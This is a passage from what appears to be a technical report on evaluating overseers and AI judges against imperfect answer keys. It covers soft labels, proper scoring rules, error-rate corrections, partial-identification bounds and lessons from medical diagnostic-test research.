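Re-checking cannot settle every dispute. Two competent experts may read the same scan differently, or a question may have two defensible answers. An ordinary key uses a hard label, which gives a single answer a probability of 1 even in these cases. A soft label gives each possible answer a probability. Researchers can take the probabilities from the share of experts who chose each answer, from the experts' stated confidence, or from a fitted model such as Dawid-Skene.

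### Expected accuracy and its ceiling

With soft labels, an overseer's score on each item is the probability the label gives to their answer, and their average score over all items is their expected accuracy. If seven of ten experts call an output flawed and three call it sound, flagging it scores 0.7 and passing it scores 0.3. Nobody can score more than 0.7 on that item, so the ceiling for a set is the average probability of each item's most likely answer. If experts are unanimous on 600 of 1,000 items, split 9-1 on 300 and split 7-3 on 100, the ceiling is 0.60 + 0.27 + 0.07, or 94%.

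Scoring against the majority's answer gives different results from the same votes. On items that split 7-3:

| Overseer | Score against the majority's answer | Expected accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| Always picks the favoured answer | 100% | 70% |
| Answers like a randomly chosen expert | 70% | 58% |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% |

The second row explains why experts score badly on disputed items. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested the prediction that a typical expert's score against a majority label equals the majority's share of the vote. Five radiologists labelled 500 chest X-rays for nine findings, and three others read the same images. When the five were unanimous, the other three matched them 95% of the time. When the five split 3-2, the other three matched the majority 63% of the time, compared with a predicted 60%.

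Disputed items can therefore hide a real difference in skill. On tubes, wires and other support devices, the three radiologists had an F1 of 0.98 where the labels were unanimous, more than 22 points above GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3. Where the vote was 3-2, the radiologists' F1 fell to 0.72 and the models averaged 0.76. Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for each level of agreement.

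That comparison is fair because the three radiologists had no part in the labels. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) shows how a comparison can mislead when people's own ratings are used to select the items they are compared on. The paper re-analysed three software benchmarks on which several people had rated each item, and found that the raters often disagreed. All six gave the same score to only 8.5% of commit messages (programmers' notes on a change) when rating how well the message described the change. On disputed summaries of code, GPT-4-turbo seemed to judge content better than people did. But a human rater seemed to have the same advantage when put in the model's place, with the other raters used to select the disputed items. Choosing items on which certain people disagree lowers those people's measured agreement, so anyone outside the group looks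 better by comparison. Over all items, the best judge from each of the three original studies did worse than a held-out human.

### Scores for stated probabilities

Expected accuracy doesn't reflect how sure the overseer was. If overseers report probabilities, researchers can use a scoring rule that does. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the overseer gave to the correct answer. In base 2, a report of 0.5 scores −1 bit, and the best possible score is 0. The agent score difference described earlier similarly uses logarithms of a judge's probabilities. The Brier score is the squared distance between the reported probability and the outcome. For two options it runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better.

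Both rules are strictly proper, which means that overseers get their best expected score only by reporting the probability they believe. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) traces this definition to Winkler and Murphy in 1968. Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being correct:

| Reported probability | Expected accuracy | Average log score (bits) | Average Brier score |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
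| 0.70 | 70% | −0.88 | 0.21 |
| 0.90 | 70% | −1.10 | 0.25 |
| 0.99 | 70% | −2.00 | 0.29 |

The log score penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. An overseer who gives the correct answer a probability of zero gets a log score of minus infinity, whereas the worst Brier score is 1. Both rules reward knowledge, which a check of calibration alone does not. For example, an overseer who always says 50% on a balanced set is perfectly calibrated, because the chosen answer is right half the time. *RCProb* (2026) recommends reporting proper scores alongside calibration for this reason.

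### Hedging under a fallible key

A proper score rewards overseers for reporting their true probability of whatever the researcher scores against. If the researcher uses a key that gives one answer per question and contains errors, the best report is the overseer's probability that the *key* gives a particular answer. If the overseer thinks an answer is right with probability *p*, and a two-option key has independent errors at rate *e*, the best report is *e* + *p*(1 − 2*e*). An overseer who is certain that the answer is right should therefore report 1 − *e*.

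The table shows the average scores of an overseer who is always right, at different levels of stated confidence.

| Reported probability | Log score, perfect key | Log score, *e* = 0.05 | Brier score, perfect key | Brier score, *e* = 0.05 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.90 | −0.15 | −0.31 | 0.0100 | 0.0500 |
| 0.95 | −0.07 | −0.29 | 0.0025 | 0.0475 |
| 0.99 | −0.01 | −0.35 | 0.0001 | 0.0491 |
| 0.999 | −0.001 | −0.50 | 0.000001 | 0.0499 |

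If 5% of the key is wrong, an infallible overseer who lowers their reports from 0.99 to 0.95 improves their average log score from −0.35 to −0.29, even though the higher confidence was justified. Errors in the key can also reverse a ranking. An overseer who is right 99% of the time and always reports 0.95 would average −0.32, ahead of the infallible overseer who reports 0.99. The Brier score, where lower is better, ranks these two correctly, with 0.049 for the infallible overseer and 0.056 for the other.

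*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) proves a related result for the log score. If some outcomes are recorded wrongly, forecasters can improve their average score by keeping their probabilities within certain limits. The benefit is small for forecasters who are often unsure. If their honest probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and 5% of outcomes are recorded wrongly, the best limits under the formula are about 0.09 and 0.91, and the improvement is under 1%. For the infallible overseer above, moving from 0.99 to 0.95 improves the score by 17%. The distortion is therefore worst for the most accurate overseers. It also matters most when the score is used to train or pay the overseer, since someone who never learns their score has no reason to hedge.

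If researchers know the key's error rate, they can remove the incentive. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, showed how to adjust a proper score so that its average equals the score against the truth. For a two-option key that errs equally often on both kinds of item, the adjusted score is

The corrected score is [(1 − *e*) × score if the key's answer is right − *e* × score if the other answer is right] / (1 − 2*e*), where *e* is the key's error rate.

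In the example, this adjustment restores the averages of −0.01 for reporting 0.99 and −0.07 for reporting 0.95. As with the corrections for accuracy, the errors must be independent and *e* must be known. The adjustment also adds noise, because the confident overseer now loses about 7 bits each time it disagrees with the key. With 100 questions, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is 0.06 bits, as large as the difference.

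Liu and Chen also score people when there is no answer key, by comparing each person's report with another person's after estimating the other person's error rates. On seven sets of human judgments, the resulting scores ranked reports much as scores based on the true answers did. *Replication Markets* (2020), a project in which people forecast whether published research findings would replicate, adopted the method because the true answers were not available. The method assumes that people's errors are conditionally independent, so it would fail if people shared a misconception.

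Soft labels only partly reduce the incentive to hedge. Suppose the experts are certain and correct on 900 items and evenly divided on the other 100, and a hard key is wrong on 50 of those 100. Under the hard key, an overseer who can't tell which items are doubtful does best by reporting 0.95 throughout. With soft labels, researchers can score the 900 clear items separately, and on those items reporting 0.99 again scores better than reporting 0.95. Labels of 0.95 on every item would not have helped. On the 100 doubtful items, even an overseer who knows the answer gets the best score by reporting 0.5, because the label is 0.5.

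### What a split vote means

Experts may split 7-3 because they are unsure about a fact, in which case one answer is right and some of them are wrong. They may also split because the question has several defensible answers. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* attributes this second kind of split to questions that are ambiguous because they leave out context, or vague because they rely on a loosely defined concept such as "stereotype". The *TASTE* researchers who weighed importance and novelty differently were answering a question with several defensible answers.

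Even for a factual question, a 7-3 vote doesn't mean a 70% chance that the majority is right. If ten experts err independently and each is right 80% of the time, the majority in a 7-3 split is right 99.6% of the time. If 5% of the questions involve a common misconception that leaves each expert only a 30% chance of being right, that figure falls to 93%. If 30% of them do, it falls to 64%. The votes on a single item look the same in all three cases.

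When experts judge independently, the vote share understates how likely the favoured answer is to be correct. *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019) describes proxy scoring, which scores forecasts against a probability obtained by pushing the group's average forecast away from 50%. This adjustment helps when people hold separate pieces of evidence, but if they share a misconception, it can move the probability further toward the wrong answer.

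### Skin conditions with uncertain labels

In *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023) applied probabilities to a medical problem with much disagreement. Classifiers used three photographs to choose among 419 skin conditions, and several dermatologists had ranked the likely conditions for each case. Earlier work combined the rankings by giving a condition full weight for first place, half for second and a third for third, and used the condition with the highest total as the answer key.

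Stutz and colleagues treated the right probabilities as unknown too. They used a statistical model to draw 1,000 sets of probabilities compatible with the dermatologists' lists. For each set, they checked whether the most probable condition was among a classifier's top three guesses, then averaged the results. In one case, the most probable condition was hemangioma (a benign growth of blood vessels) in some draws and melanoma (a dangerous cancer) in others. A classifier that listed both always got credit, while one that left out melanoma got credit in 70% of the draws under one statistical model and 52% under another.

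The most probable condition was significantly uncertain in at least a quarter of the cases. Top-three accuracy could vary by up to 4 percentage points between the best and worst draws, and the old key typically overestimated this accuracy. When Stutz and colleagues required a classifier's top three guesses to match the three most probable conditions, scores fell sharply and the ranking of the four classifiers changed. The risk level (low, medium or high), which matters more to patients, was also uncertain in many cases.

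These figures depend on how far the researchers trust the dermatologists. The model has a setting for this trust. The data could not determine its value, so Stutz and colleagues reported results over a range of values. They warn that adding more annotators might not bring the probabilities closer to the truth, because the model of how annotators behave may be wrong. The model assumes, for example, that dermatologists err independently once the probabilities are fixed. Some of the uncertainty comes from the photographs, which may not contain enough information to settle the diagnosis, so an overseer who also had a biopsy result could know the correct diagnosis and still lose points against these labels.

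A companion paper, *Conformal Prediction Under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2023), tested classifiers that return a set of possible conditions. The researchers used majority labels to make the sets large enough to contain the right condition 72% of the time. The sets fell short of that target by about 10% on average when measured against the dermatologists' range of opinions.

### Judges and questions with several defensible answers

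*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studIed the other kind of split vote. Researchers usually make raters choose one option, which the paper calls forced choice. Raters can instead mark every option they consider reasonable, which gives a response set.

Forced choice can make two different situations look the same. Suppose 70% of raters call a comment toxic. This could be because 70% think "toxic" is the only reasonable answer and 30% think "not toxic" is, or because everyone finds both answers reasonable and 70% happen to pick "toxic". A website that removes comments when at least 80% of people find "toxic" a reasonable description should keep the comment in the first situation and remove it in the second. Soft labels made from the forced choices are 70/30 in both situations, so the website can't use them to decide.

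This affects which AI judge looks best, because people and models may settle the same ambiguity differently. If people and a judge both find two answers reasonable but usually pick different ones, the judge will look like a poor match. In a test with five commercial models rating toxicity, the usual validation methods selected a judge that performed 34% worse than the one chosen with response sets. The final version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, extended the work to 11 rating tasks and nine models, and found that the usual methods again selected judges that performed worse, by up to 31%.

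An oversight experiment could use response sets by giving credit for any answer that most experts consider defensible. The experts would need clear instructions, because someone who marks both answers may mean that both are right or may not know which is right. Experimenters would have reason to accept either answer in the first case, but to find a better expert in the second.

### Benefits and costs of soft labels

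Soft labels keep information that a majority vote discards. *Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition* (2026) points out that, after a tie, a model can be marked wrong for an answer that as many listeners chose as the one marked correct. Majority labels can also make a model overconfident. In *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) created data in which one group of items always split 70-30, then used majority labels to adjust a classifier's confidence. The adjustment cut its calibration error against the majority labels from 3.3% to 1.1%, but raised its error against the full range of opinion from 6.3% to 9.6%.

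Tao and colleagues call an answer drawn at random from the annotators the "true label". That is a reasonable target for predicting what an expert will say, but not for determining who is right. On factual questions, it can be worse than a majority vote. Suppose annotators split 7-3 on every item and the majority is always right. A 10-point gap in true accuracy between two protocols stays at 10 points when they are scored against the majority's answer, but shrinks to 4 points in expected accuracy against a randomly drawn answer.

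Most datasets also have too few experts per item to show how divided opinion is. If 70% of all experts favour one answer, a panel of three will still be unanimous 37% of the time. Ceilings estimated from such panels would average 79% instead of 70%, and panels of five would give 75%. The overseer's expected accuracy is easier to estimate. Scoring each item against one randomly chosen expert gives the same average as scoring against the whole population of experts, though with more noise. Tao and colleagues similarly found that, for calibration, one annotation per item worked as well as the full set of votes.

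Scoring against labels from a model can also make classifiers trained on such labels look more accurate. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) compared classifiers on ambiguous images of handwritten digits. Those trained on synthetic soft labels seemed far more accurate than those trained on people's labels, but only when the synthetic labels were also used for scoring.

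Soft labels still reward popular mistakes, though less than a majority vote does. If eight of ten experts share a misconception, an overseer who repeats it earns 0.8 and one who avoids it earns 0.2, instead of the 1 and 0 they would earn under a majority vote. If all ten share it, the soft label is the same as the wrong hard label.

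## Bounds and sensitivity analysis when the key's error is unknown

Most corrections for a flawed key require its error rate, an assumption that its errors are independent of the overseer's, or both. Researchers who can't justify either can still calculate the range of true accuracies that fits their results, and how bad the key would have to be to overturn a conclusion.

### How far a score can be from the truth

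Solving *m* = *a* + *e*(2*s* − 1) for true accuracy gives *a* = *m* + *e*(1 − 2*s*). An overseer who avoids every error in the key has *s* = 0 and a true accuracy of *m* + *e*. One who repeats every error has *s* = 1 and a true accuracy of *m* − *e*. Therefore

*m* − *e* ≤ *a* ≤ *m* + *e*.

If researchers know only an upper limit on the key's error rate *e*, they can use that limit as *e*, because any smaller error rate gives a narrower range inside the one they calculate. The bounds also hold for questions with more than two options, since each key error can change an overseer's score by at most one point.

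The overseer in the first worked example scored 77.2% against a key with a 10% error rate, so their true accuracy is between 67.2% and 87.2%. If the overseer's errors are independent of the key's, their true accuracy is 84%.

### The gap between two protocols

When two protocols judge the same two-option items, only the items on which their verdicts differ affect the gap. If the key is wrong on one of these, it gives the point to the wrong protocol, which shifts the gap by two points. The number of such errors can't exceed the total number of key errors or the number of disagreements. If the protocols differ on a share *d* of the items, the true gap is therefore within

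2 × (the smaller of *e* and *d*)

of the measured gap.

In the earlier example of a reversed ranking, protocol B led protocol A by 6 points and *e* was 0.10, so B's true lead could be anywhere from −14 to 26 points. If the two protocols gave different verdicts on only 80 of the 1,000 questions, neither can be more than 8 points better than the other, whatever the key's errors. That range still doesn't show which is better, but it rules out a large advantage for either.

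Protocols tested on different questions don't get this benefit, because each score can be off by as much as its own key's error rate. In the 2023 study of human debaters, debate led consultancy by 10 points, and debaters rated the key probably or certainly incorrect on about 3% of questions. If 3% of each protocol's key was wrong, the true lead was between 4 and 16 points, before allowing for sampling error.

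### Unknown rate or unknown dependence

*TASTE* tests whether models can judge research proposals. Baig and colleagues estimated from 85 pairs that other researchers agreed with its answer key 77% of the time. If those researchers' errors are independent of the key's, the key's accuracy could be anywhere from 77% (if the researchers never err) to 100% (if they make all the errors). The table shows what Fable 5's true accuracy could be across that range, given its measured 60%.

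| Key error rate | Model's errors independent of the key's? | Fable 5's true accuracy |
|---|---|---:|
| Between 0 and 23% | Yes | 60% to 69% |
| Exactly 13.3% | Unknown | 47% to 73% |
| Between 0 and 23% | Unknown | 37% to 83% |

Not knowing the key's error rate leaves a range of 9 points, whereas not knowing how the key's errors depend on the overseer's leaves a range of 27 points, even if the error rate is known exactly. Unknown dependence also adds more uncertainty in general. For an overseer who does better than chance, the correction under independence is at most *e*, but the range without independence can be 2*e* wide.

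Even the last row isn't a true worst case, because the key could be less than 77% accurate if the researchers share mistakes.

### Bounds on sensitivity and specificity

Umemneku Chikere and colleagues found seven methods for correcting a test's scores when the reference standard's error rates are known. Only one, from *Biomarker validation with an imperfect reference* (Emerson and colleagues, 2018), gives an upper and a lower limit instead of a single value. Emerson and colleagues wanted to evaluate a marker for acute kidney injury without a gold standard.

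This reasoning applies to the earlier set of 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are flawed. The key and the overseer have about 73 flagged outputs in common. The key mislabels 27 sound outputs as flawed, and the overseer may have flagged anywhere from none to all of those, so between 46 and 73 of the shared flags are real flaws. The key also misses 10 flaws, and the overseer may have caught any number of them. The overseer's sensitivity is therefore between 0.46 and 0.83. Its true sensitivity is 0.80, and its raw score against the key is 0.63.

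The overseer flagged 125 outputs, so each additional real flaw among them means one fewer false alarm. A sensitivity of 0.46 implies a specificity of 0.91, and a sensitivity of 0.83 implies 0.95. The lowest sensitivity therefore can't occur with the highest specificity.

Obradović (2022), in *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests*, proved that limits of this kind are the narrowest possible without further assumptions. Economists call this partial identification, which means that the data narrow a quantity only to a range. In one of his examples, a test agrees with its reference on 90% of people, and the reference has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.90. The test's own sensitivity and specificity could be anywhere from 0.80 to 1. The standard correction, which assumes independence, would put both at exactly 1, even though the data also fit values as low as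 0.80.

Obradović then assumes a "tendency to wrongly agree", meaning that when the reference errs, the test is at least as likely to make the same mistake as to avoid it. In this report's notation, *s* is at least one half. True accuracy then can't exceed measured accuracy, and the range shrinks to between 0.80 and 0.90. If the assumption holds only for people who have the disease, the upper limit is 0.95. The assumption suits a test that uses the same kind of sample as the reference, since a swab that missed the virus would make both wrong.

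Emerson and colleagues also showed that the tests' errors can be independent only if the share of people with the disease falls within a certain range. In Obradović's example, where each test is positive for half of the people, that range is about 44% to 56% if the reference's error rates are unknown. If other evidence put the share at 30%, researchers would know that the errors were not independent.

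### Tipping points

Researchers can also calculate how much key error would overturn a conclusion, which is called a tipping-point analysis. The knee X-ray study by Baltay and colleagues recorded 2,550 assisted verdicts, from 51 students who each judged 50 images. By the repository's labels, seeing the classifier's answer led students to correct 184 wrong verdicts and change 59 right ones to wrong, a net gain of 125 correct verdicts, or 4.9 percentage points.

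If the answer key's label for a credited correction is wrong, the assistance actually spoiled a correct verdict, and rescoring it lowers the net gain by two. After 62 such changes, the net gain would be one verdict, and after 63 it would become a net loss of one.

Those 63 verdicts are only 2.5% of the total, but that percentage overstates how fragile the result is. The relevant count is the number of images, because one wrong label affects every student who judged that image. One wrong label could not erase the gain, because at most 51 students could have corrected their verdicts on any one image. Two could, if the corrections were concentrated enough. On the 23 images that the radiologists could not classify, students corrected 116 verdicts and spoiled 26, a net gain of about four per image. Reversing the labels on the 16 of these images with the largest gains would erase the overall gain,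 however unevenly the corrections were spread. The tipping point is between 2 and 16 images, or 4% to 32% of the key. Counts of corrected and spoiled verdicts for each image would give the exact number.

The radiologists reversed five of the key's labels on the 27 images they could classify, which reduced the net gain on those images from 35 verdicts to 21. Counting the other 23 images as negative brings the total to 14 reversals, and counting them as positive brings it to 19. The estimated benefit of assistance over the unaided session was smaller with 14 reversals than with 19, so a tipping point depends on which labels are wrong as well as how many.

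### Panels of judges without independence

Latent class models get their estimates from assumptions about how raters' errors are related. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, dropped those assumptions and let the errors of several language models judging the same items be related in any way. They proved that we then can't learn anything from the verdicts alone about how many items are truly flawed, because judges whose votes had nothing to do with the truth could have produced the same pattern. Assuming that flawed items get at least as many "flawed" votes as sound ones doesn't help, since the two could still get equally many.

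A sample with trusted labels does help. Suppose it shows that a judge flags at least a share *α* of flawed items and passes at least a share *β* of sound ones. If the judge flags a share *f* of all items, then

(*f* + *β* − 1)/*β* ≤ share of flawed items ≤ *f*/*α*.

The upper limit holds because the judge flags at least a share *α* of the flawed items. The lower limit holds because the judge flags at most all the flawed items and a share 1 − *β* of the sound ones.

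Chen and colleagues tried this on 1,000 texts, 65% of which experts considered toxic. GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude-2 had each judged every text.

| What researchers stored | Range for the share of toxic texts |
|---|---:|
| Number of "toxic" votes for each text | 35% to 73% |
| Each model's vote | 50% to 71% |
| Each model's vote, allowing for uncertainty in its error rates | 47% to 74% |

Storing each model's vote nearly halved the range because the researchers could then rely on GPT-4, the most accurate model. The other two models' votes did not narrow it further. For a larger set of 28,194 texts, only the vote counts remained, and the range was 55% to 100%.

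The same formula can bound an overseer's accuracy if "the overseer is right" is treated as the condition and "the key agrees" as the flag. Suppose a re-checked sample shows that the key agrees with at least 85% of right verdicts and disagrees with at least 85% of wrong ones. Then an overseer who scores 77.2% against the key is between 73% and 91% accurate, whether or not the key's errors are independent of the overseer's.

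### Judges with bounded error rates

Limits on a judge's error rates can also make an estimate more stable. Feng and colleagues added such limits to their test for certifying that a model's failure rate is low enough. In simulations with 10,000 judge verdicts, the limits made the test less likely to reject an acceptable model, especially with fewer than 50 human labels. Even loose limits helped, such as assuming that the judge flags at least half of failures and at most half of sound answers. Their tight limits were within 1% to 5% of the judge's true rates, but researchers would rarely know those rates so well in practice.

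*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* derives the limits from the human labels. For example, if a judge flagged 22 of 25 confirmed failures, the method would limit the judge's sensitivity to a 75% credible interval of about 0.77 to 0.93. It then finds the failure rate and judge error rates that best fit all the data within those limits. This reduced the average squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods that treat all items alike. A version that sets separate limits for different levels of judge confidence reduced it by up to about 30%.

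The method gives a steadier estimate but not a worst-case bound. A 75% interval is expected to miss the true rate about a quarter of the time, and the estimate is biased when the limits exclude that rate. Like the earlier corrections for model judges, the method also needs trusted labels.

### Priors on the error rate and shared errors

Worst-case bounds give the most extreme values of *s* as much weight as the most plausible ones. In a Bayesian analysis, researchers instead state how likely they think different values of *e* and *s* are. They draw many pairs of values from these prior distributions and calculate *a* = *m* + *e*(1 − 2*s*) for each.

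Take the overseer who scored 77.2%, and suppose the prior for *e* is centred on 10%, with about as much uncertainty as a re-check of 100 questions would leave. Ignoring sampling error in the score, the middle 95% of the results would be:

| Assumption about *s* | True accuracy |
|---|---:|
| Anything from 0 to 1, equally likely | 66% to 88% |
| Anything from 0 to 0.5, equally likely | 77% to 90% |
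| Independent errors | 80% to 91% |

The prior for *s* matters a great deal, and testing more questions will hardly correct a poor one, because many combinations of *a*, *e* and *s* produce the same score. Fanshawe and colleagues had a similar problem when they modelled repeated screening for colorectal cancer. Their data had only eight possible patterns of results, too few to estimate every error rate and dependence term, so they assumed that the reference standard never gave false positives and that its errors were independent of the screening test's.

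Medical studies often vary the assumed error rates of the reference standard but still assume that its errors are independent of the test's. Halil, Sitnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of AI-Based Software BrainScan*, tested stroke-detection software on 1,419 emergency head scans. They corrected its scores under a range of assumed error rates for the reference diagnosis, and the results were stable across all the rates their data allowed. But they assumed throughout that the reference's mistakes were unrelated to the software's, which is the assumption most likely to fail. The reference diagnosis relied partly on the same scans, so both could miss a stroke too faint to see.

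The summary of such an analysis can also make the result look more certain than it is. *Rapid point-of-care quantification of high-sensitivity C-reactive protein in pulpal blood*, a pilot study of a test for inflamed teeth, ran 10,000 simulations with assumed error rates for the clinical diagnosis. The study calls specificity "robust" and reports a median corrected value of 83%, with a range of 75% to 91%, but that range covers only the middle half of the simulations.

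### A grid for reporting

A grid with *e* down the side and *s* across the top is a simple way to report all this. Suppose a developer requires overseers to be right at least 75% of the time, and one scores 77.2% against the key. Each cell gives the overseer's true accuracy for that *e* and *s*, in bold if it is below 75%.

| Key error rate | *s* = 0 | *s* = 0.25 | *s* = 0.5 | *s* = 0.75 | *s* = 1 |
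|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2% | 79.2% | 78.2% | 77.2% | 76.2% | 75.2% |
| 5% | 82.2% | 79.7% | 77.2% | **74.7%** | **72.2%** |
| 10% | 87.2% | 82.2% | 77.2% | **72.2%** | **67.2%** |
| 15% | 92.2% | 84.7% | 77.2% | **69.7%** | **62.2%** |

The overseer meets the requirement unless *e*(2*s* − 1) is more than 0.022. If they repeat no more than half of the key's errors, they pass at any error rate in the grid. If they repeat three-quarters, they fail once more than 4.4% of the key is wrong.

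Researchers should mark the cells they consider plausible and give their evidence. For *e*, this could be an audit of the key, and for *s*, what they know about the overseer's sources. They should also show how far sampling error could move the boundary and cross out combinations inconsistent with the data.

To compare two protocols, evaluators can put the difference *s*₁ − *s*₂ across the top of the table and subtract 2*e*(*s*₁ − *s*₂) from the measured gap in each cell. For example, protocol B's measured lead of 6 points disappears when *e* is 0.10 and the share of the key's errors that B repeats exceeds A's by 0.3.

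Obradović argues that conventional studies already choose a value of *e*, because treating the reference as perfect assumes an error rate of zero. This is a reply to researchers who may object that they have no basis for choosing values.

### Data that narrow the bounds

A modest amount of extra data can narrow the 20-point range. The overseer who scored 77.2% disagreed with the key on 228 of 1,000 questions. If experts re-checked those questions and made no errors, they would find 84 mistakes in the key, and the score would rise to 85.6%. This is too high as a final score but valid as an upper limit, because the re-check misses key errors on questions where the overseer and the key agreed. If the key has at most 100 errors in total, at most 16 are on those questions, so true accuracy is at least 84.0%. The re-check therefore reduces the range from 20 points to 1.6. If the key could have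 150 errors, the lower limit would be 79.0%.

Knowing that a key errs in only one direction can help just as much. Obradović re-examined the study behind the US emergency authorisation of BinaxNOW, a rapid COVID-19 test. The study's reference was PCR, which he assumed finds 90% of infections and never gives a false positive. The rapid test missed 15.4% of the people who tested positive by PCR. Out of every 100 infected people, PCR would therefore find 90, and the rapid test would find 76 of those. The rapid test could also have found at most about four of the other 10, because so few people tested positive on it alone. It therefore misses between 20% and 24% of infections, a narrow range that excludes the published 15.4%.

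Very high agreement with a flawed key also narrows the range. The document classifier that matched 98.8% of RVL-CDIP's labels could be at most 90.7% accurate, as calculated earlier, and must be at least 88.3% accurate, so the range is only 2.4 points wide.

If the key is good enough, researchers may be able to bound the effect of its errors without extra data. In the 2022 sandwiching experiment, people using the model scored 9.8 points higher on MMLU than the model did alone with its best prompting method. If 1.42% of the key was wrong, the true lead was between about 7 and 12.6 points even in the worst case, ignoring sampling error. The bounds for *TASTE* are much harder to narrow, because there is no better standard for settling the disputed pairs than the researchers' own preferences.

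## Which diagnostic-test corrections suit oversight experiments

The equations that correct a blood test's score can also correct an overseer's, because they describe agreement between any two fallible raters. Medicine also has decades of recorded failures to learn from. But the corrections rely on assumptions about patients and tests, some of which are much harder to defend for AI-assisted overseers.

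### A fact to be right or wrong about

The question of which research idea is better may not have a correct answer, unlike whether a patient has an infection or what a calculation comes to. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) asked ten people to choose between a research direction that a paper's authors had recommended and an alternative. They declined to choose in 13 of 108 cases and picked the recommended direction in 58 of the other 95, or 61%. The other 39% of choices could reflect participants' mistakes, poor recommendations, or differences in what people value.

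A correction that estimates the key's error rate from disagreement between experts counts all disagreement as error. Suppose a second expert agrees with a two-option key on 82% of items. If the two experts are equally accurate and err independently, the key is wrong on 10% of items, and an overseer who scores 74% has a corrected accuracy of 80%. But if the experts disagree only because they value different things, the key has no errors to correct, and the correction wrongly adds six points. A latent class model can fail similarly, because its two classes may separate popular options from unpopular ones.

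When a question has no definite answer, experimenters can ask one that does, such as "Which proposal would most of these researchers prefer?" However, someone who predicts preferences well may still be a poor judge of research. Experimenters can also use decisions whose outcomes are known. In *The Tasteful Agent* (2026), reviewers who had seen the outcome supported the benchmark's label in 170 of the 172 judgments where they had a clear preference. Knowing the outcome probably made them more likely to agree. Outcomes are also an imperfect guide, because a sensible choice can still turn out badly.

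### Error rates that change

An error rate measured on one set of items can safely be used to correct verdicts on another only if the rater errs equally often on both. Guo had two model judges look for wrong labels in the half of ImageNet-Hard that doesn't come from ImageNet. Correcting their verdicts with their error rates on other image sets gave estimates that 42% to 87% of the labels were wrong. With error rates measured against human labels, the estimate was 48%, close to the 41% that people found directly.

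An overseer's accuracy also varies with question difficulty, practice and the assistant. A correction that uses only the key's error rate still works despite this variation, but it fails when the key is also worse on hard questions. In the earlier example with 800 easy questions and 200 hard ones, the overseer's true accuracy is 88% and the measured accuracy is 84.6%. Correcting with the key's average error rate of 10% gives 93%, which is further from the true accuracy than the uncorrected score.

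Correcting the easy and hard questions separately gives the right answer on average. However, the key is wrong on 40% of the hard questions, so correcting them multiplies their sampling error by five and leaves the overall estimate uncertain by about 7 points either way. Splitting the data also leaves fewer labels for estimating each error rate. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), the judge's specificity on one film catalogue was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates for that catalogue were negative.

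Different protocols can produce different kinds of mistakes. In one of Elasky and colleagues' pairings of models, the judge accepted wrong solutions on 8.3% of tasks after a debate and never rejected a correct one. In a consultancy that gave it no transcript to read, it accepted wrong solutions on 13.3% of tasks and rejected correct ones on 10.8%. A latent class model fitted to both protocols together would average these rates and describe neither protocol accurately, so researchers should fit each protocol separately. Asking the questions in random order also keeps practice effects from correlating with the key's errors.

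### Overseers who share the key's sources

Obradović calls the assumption of independent errors "generally untenable" even for medical tests. An AI assistant may have learned from the same sources as the key and so share its errors. Adding more models as raters may not help much because, as *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) points out, models share pretraining data, model families and post-training.

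*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine model judges provided about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine disagreed with the reference label on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Some of those 51 reference labels may be wrong, which would make the judges' errors look more correlated than they are.

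Correcting for a known error rate improves the score only if the overseer repeats few of the key's errors. If an overseer is 84% accurate and the key is wrong on 10% of two-option questions, the corrected score is closer to the truth than the raw score only if the overseer repeats less than about 31% of the key's errors. For a 95%-accurate overseer and a key that is wrong on 5%, the limit is about 26%. Above these limits, the corrected score is too high.

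Experimenters can make independence more plausible by using unpublished questions and having people write the key without the assistant. The method in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* makes a weaker assumption than independence but needs at least three imperfect raters. It allows raters to share errors explained by an item's observed features, such as the difficulty of a text, but not errors from a common misconception that those features don't capture. With a fourth rater, experimenters can test the assumption statistically, though they can't prove it.

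Researchers with enough raters can also remove each suspect one in turn and refit the model. Asselineau and colleagues did this with their three immunological tests for campylobacter, and the estimates hardly changed. Stable estimates are reassuring, but all the remaining raters could still share a mistake.

### Different subjects as different populations

Hui and Walter's method needs only two raters, but each rater must be equally accurate on two sets of items. Splitting items by subject rarely meets this condition. One of Fiedler's judges, assessing the same model's answers in both subjects, had a Youden's *J* of 0.64 in mathematics and 0.18 in biology. Answer keys also vary in accuracy by subject, as the MMLU audit found when it compared virology with philosophy.

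Suppose half of the answers are flawed in one subject and a fifth in another. The key has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.95 in both, but the overseer is 80% accurate in the first subject and 90% in the second. The method would estimate the key's sensitivity as 0.81, its specificity as 0.99, and the shares of flawed answers as 62% and 28%. If the overseer's two accuracies were swapped, the sum of the key's estimated sensitivity and specificity would exceed 2, which is impossible.

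Experimenters could instead divide one pool of questions at random and insert extra errors into one half. Hui and Walter's method would still require overseers to spot inserted errors as well as natural ones. Anyone able to insert errors also has a more direct way to test an overseer, so the method is of little use in most oversight experiments.

### Overseers trained against the key

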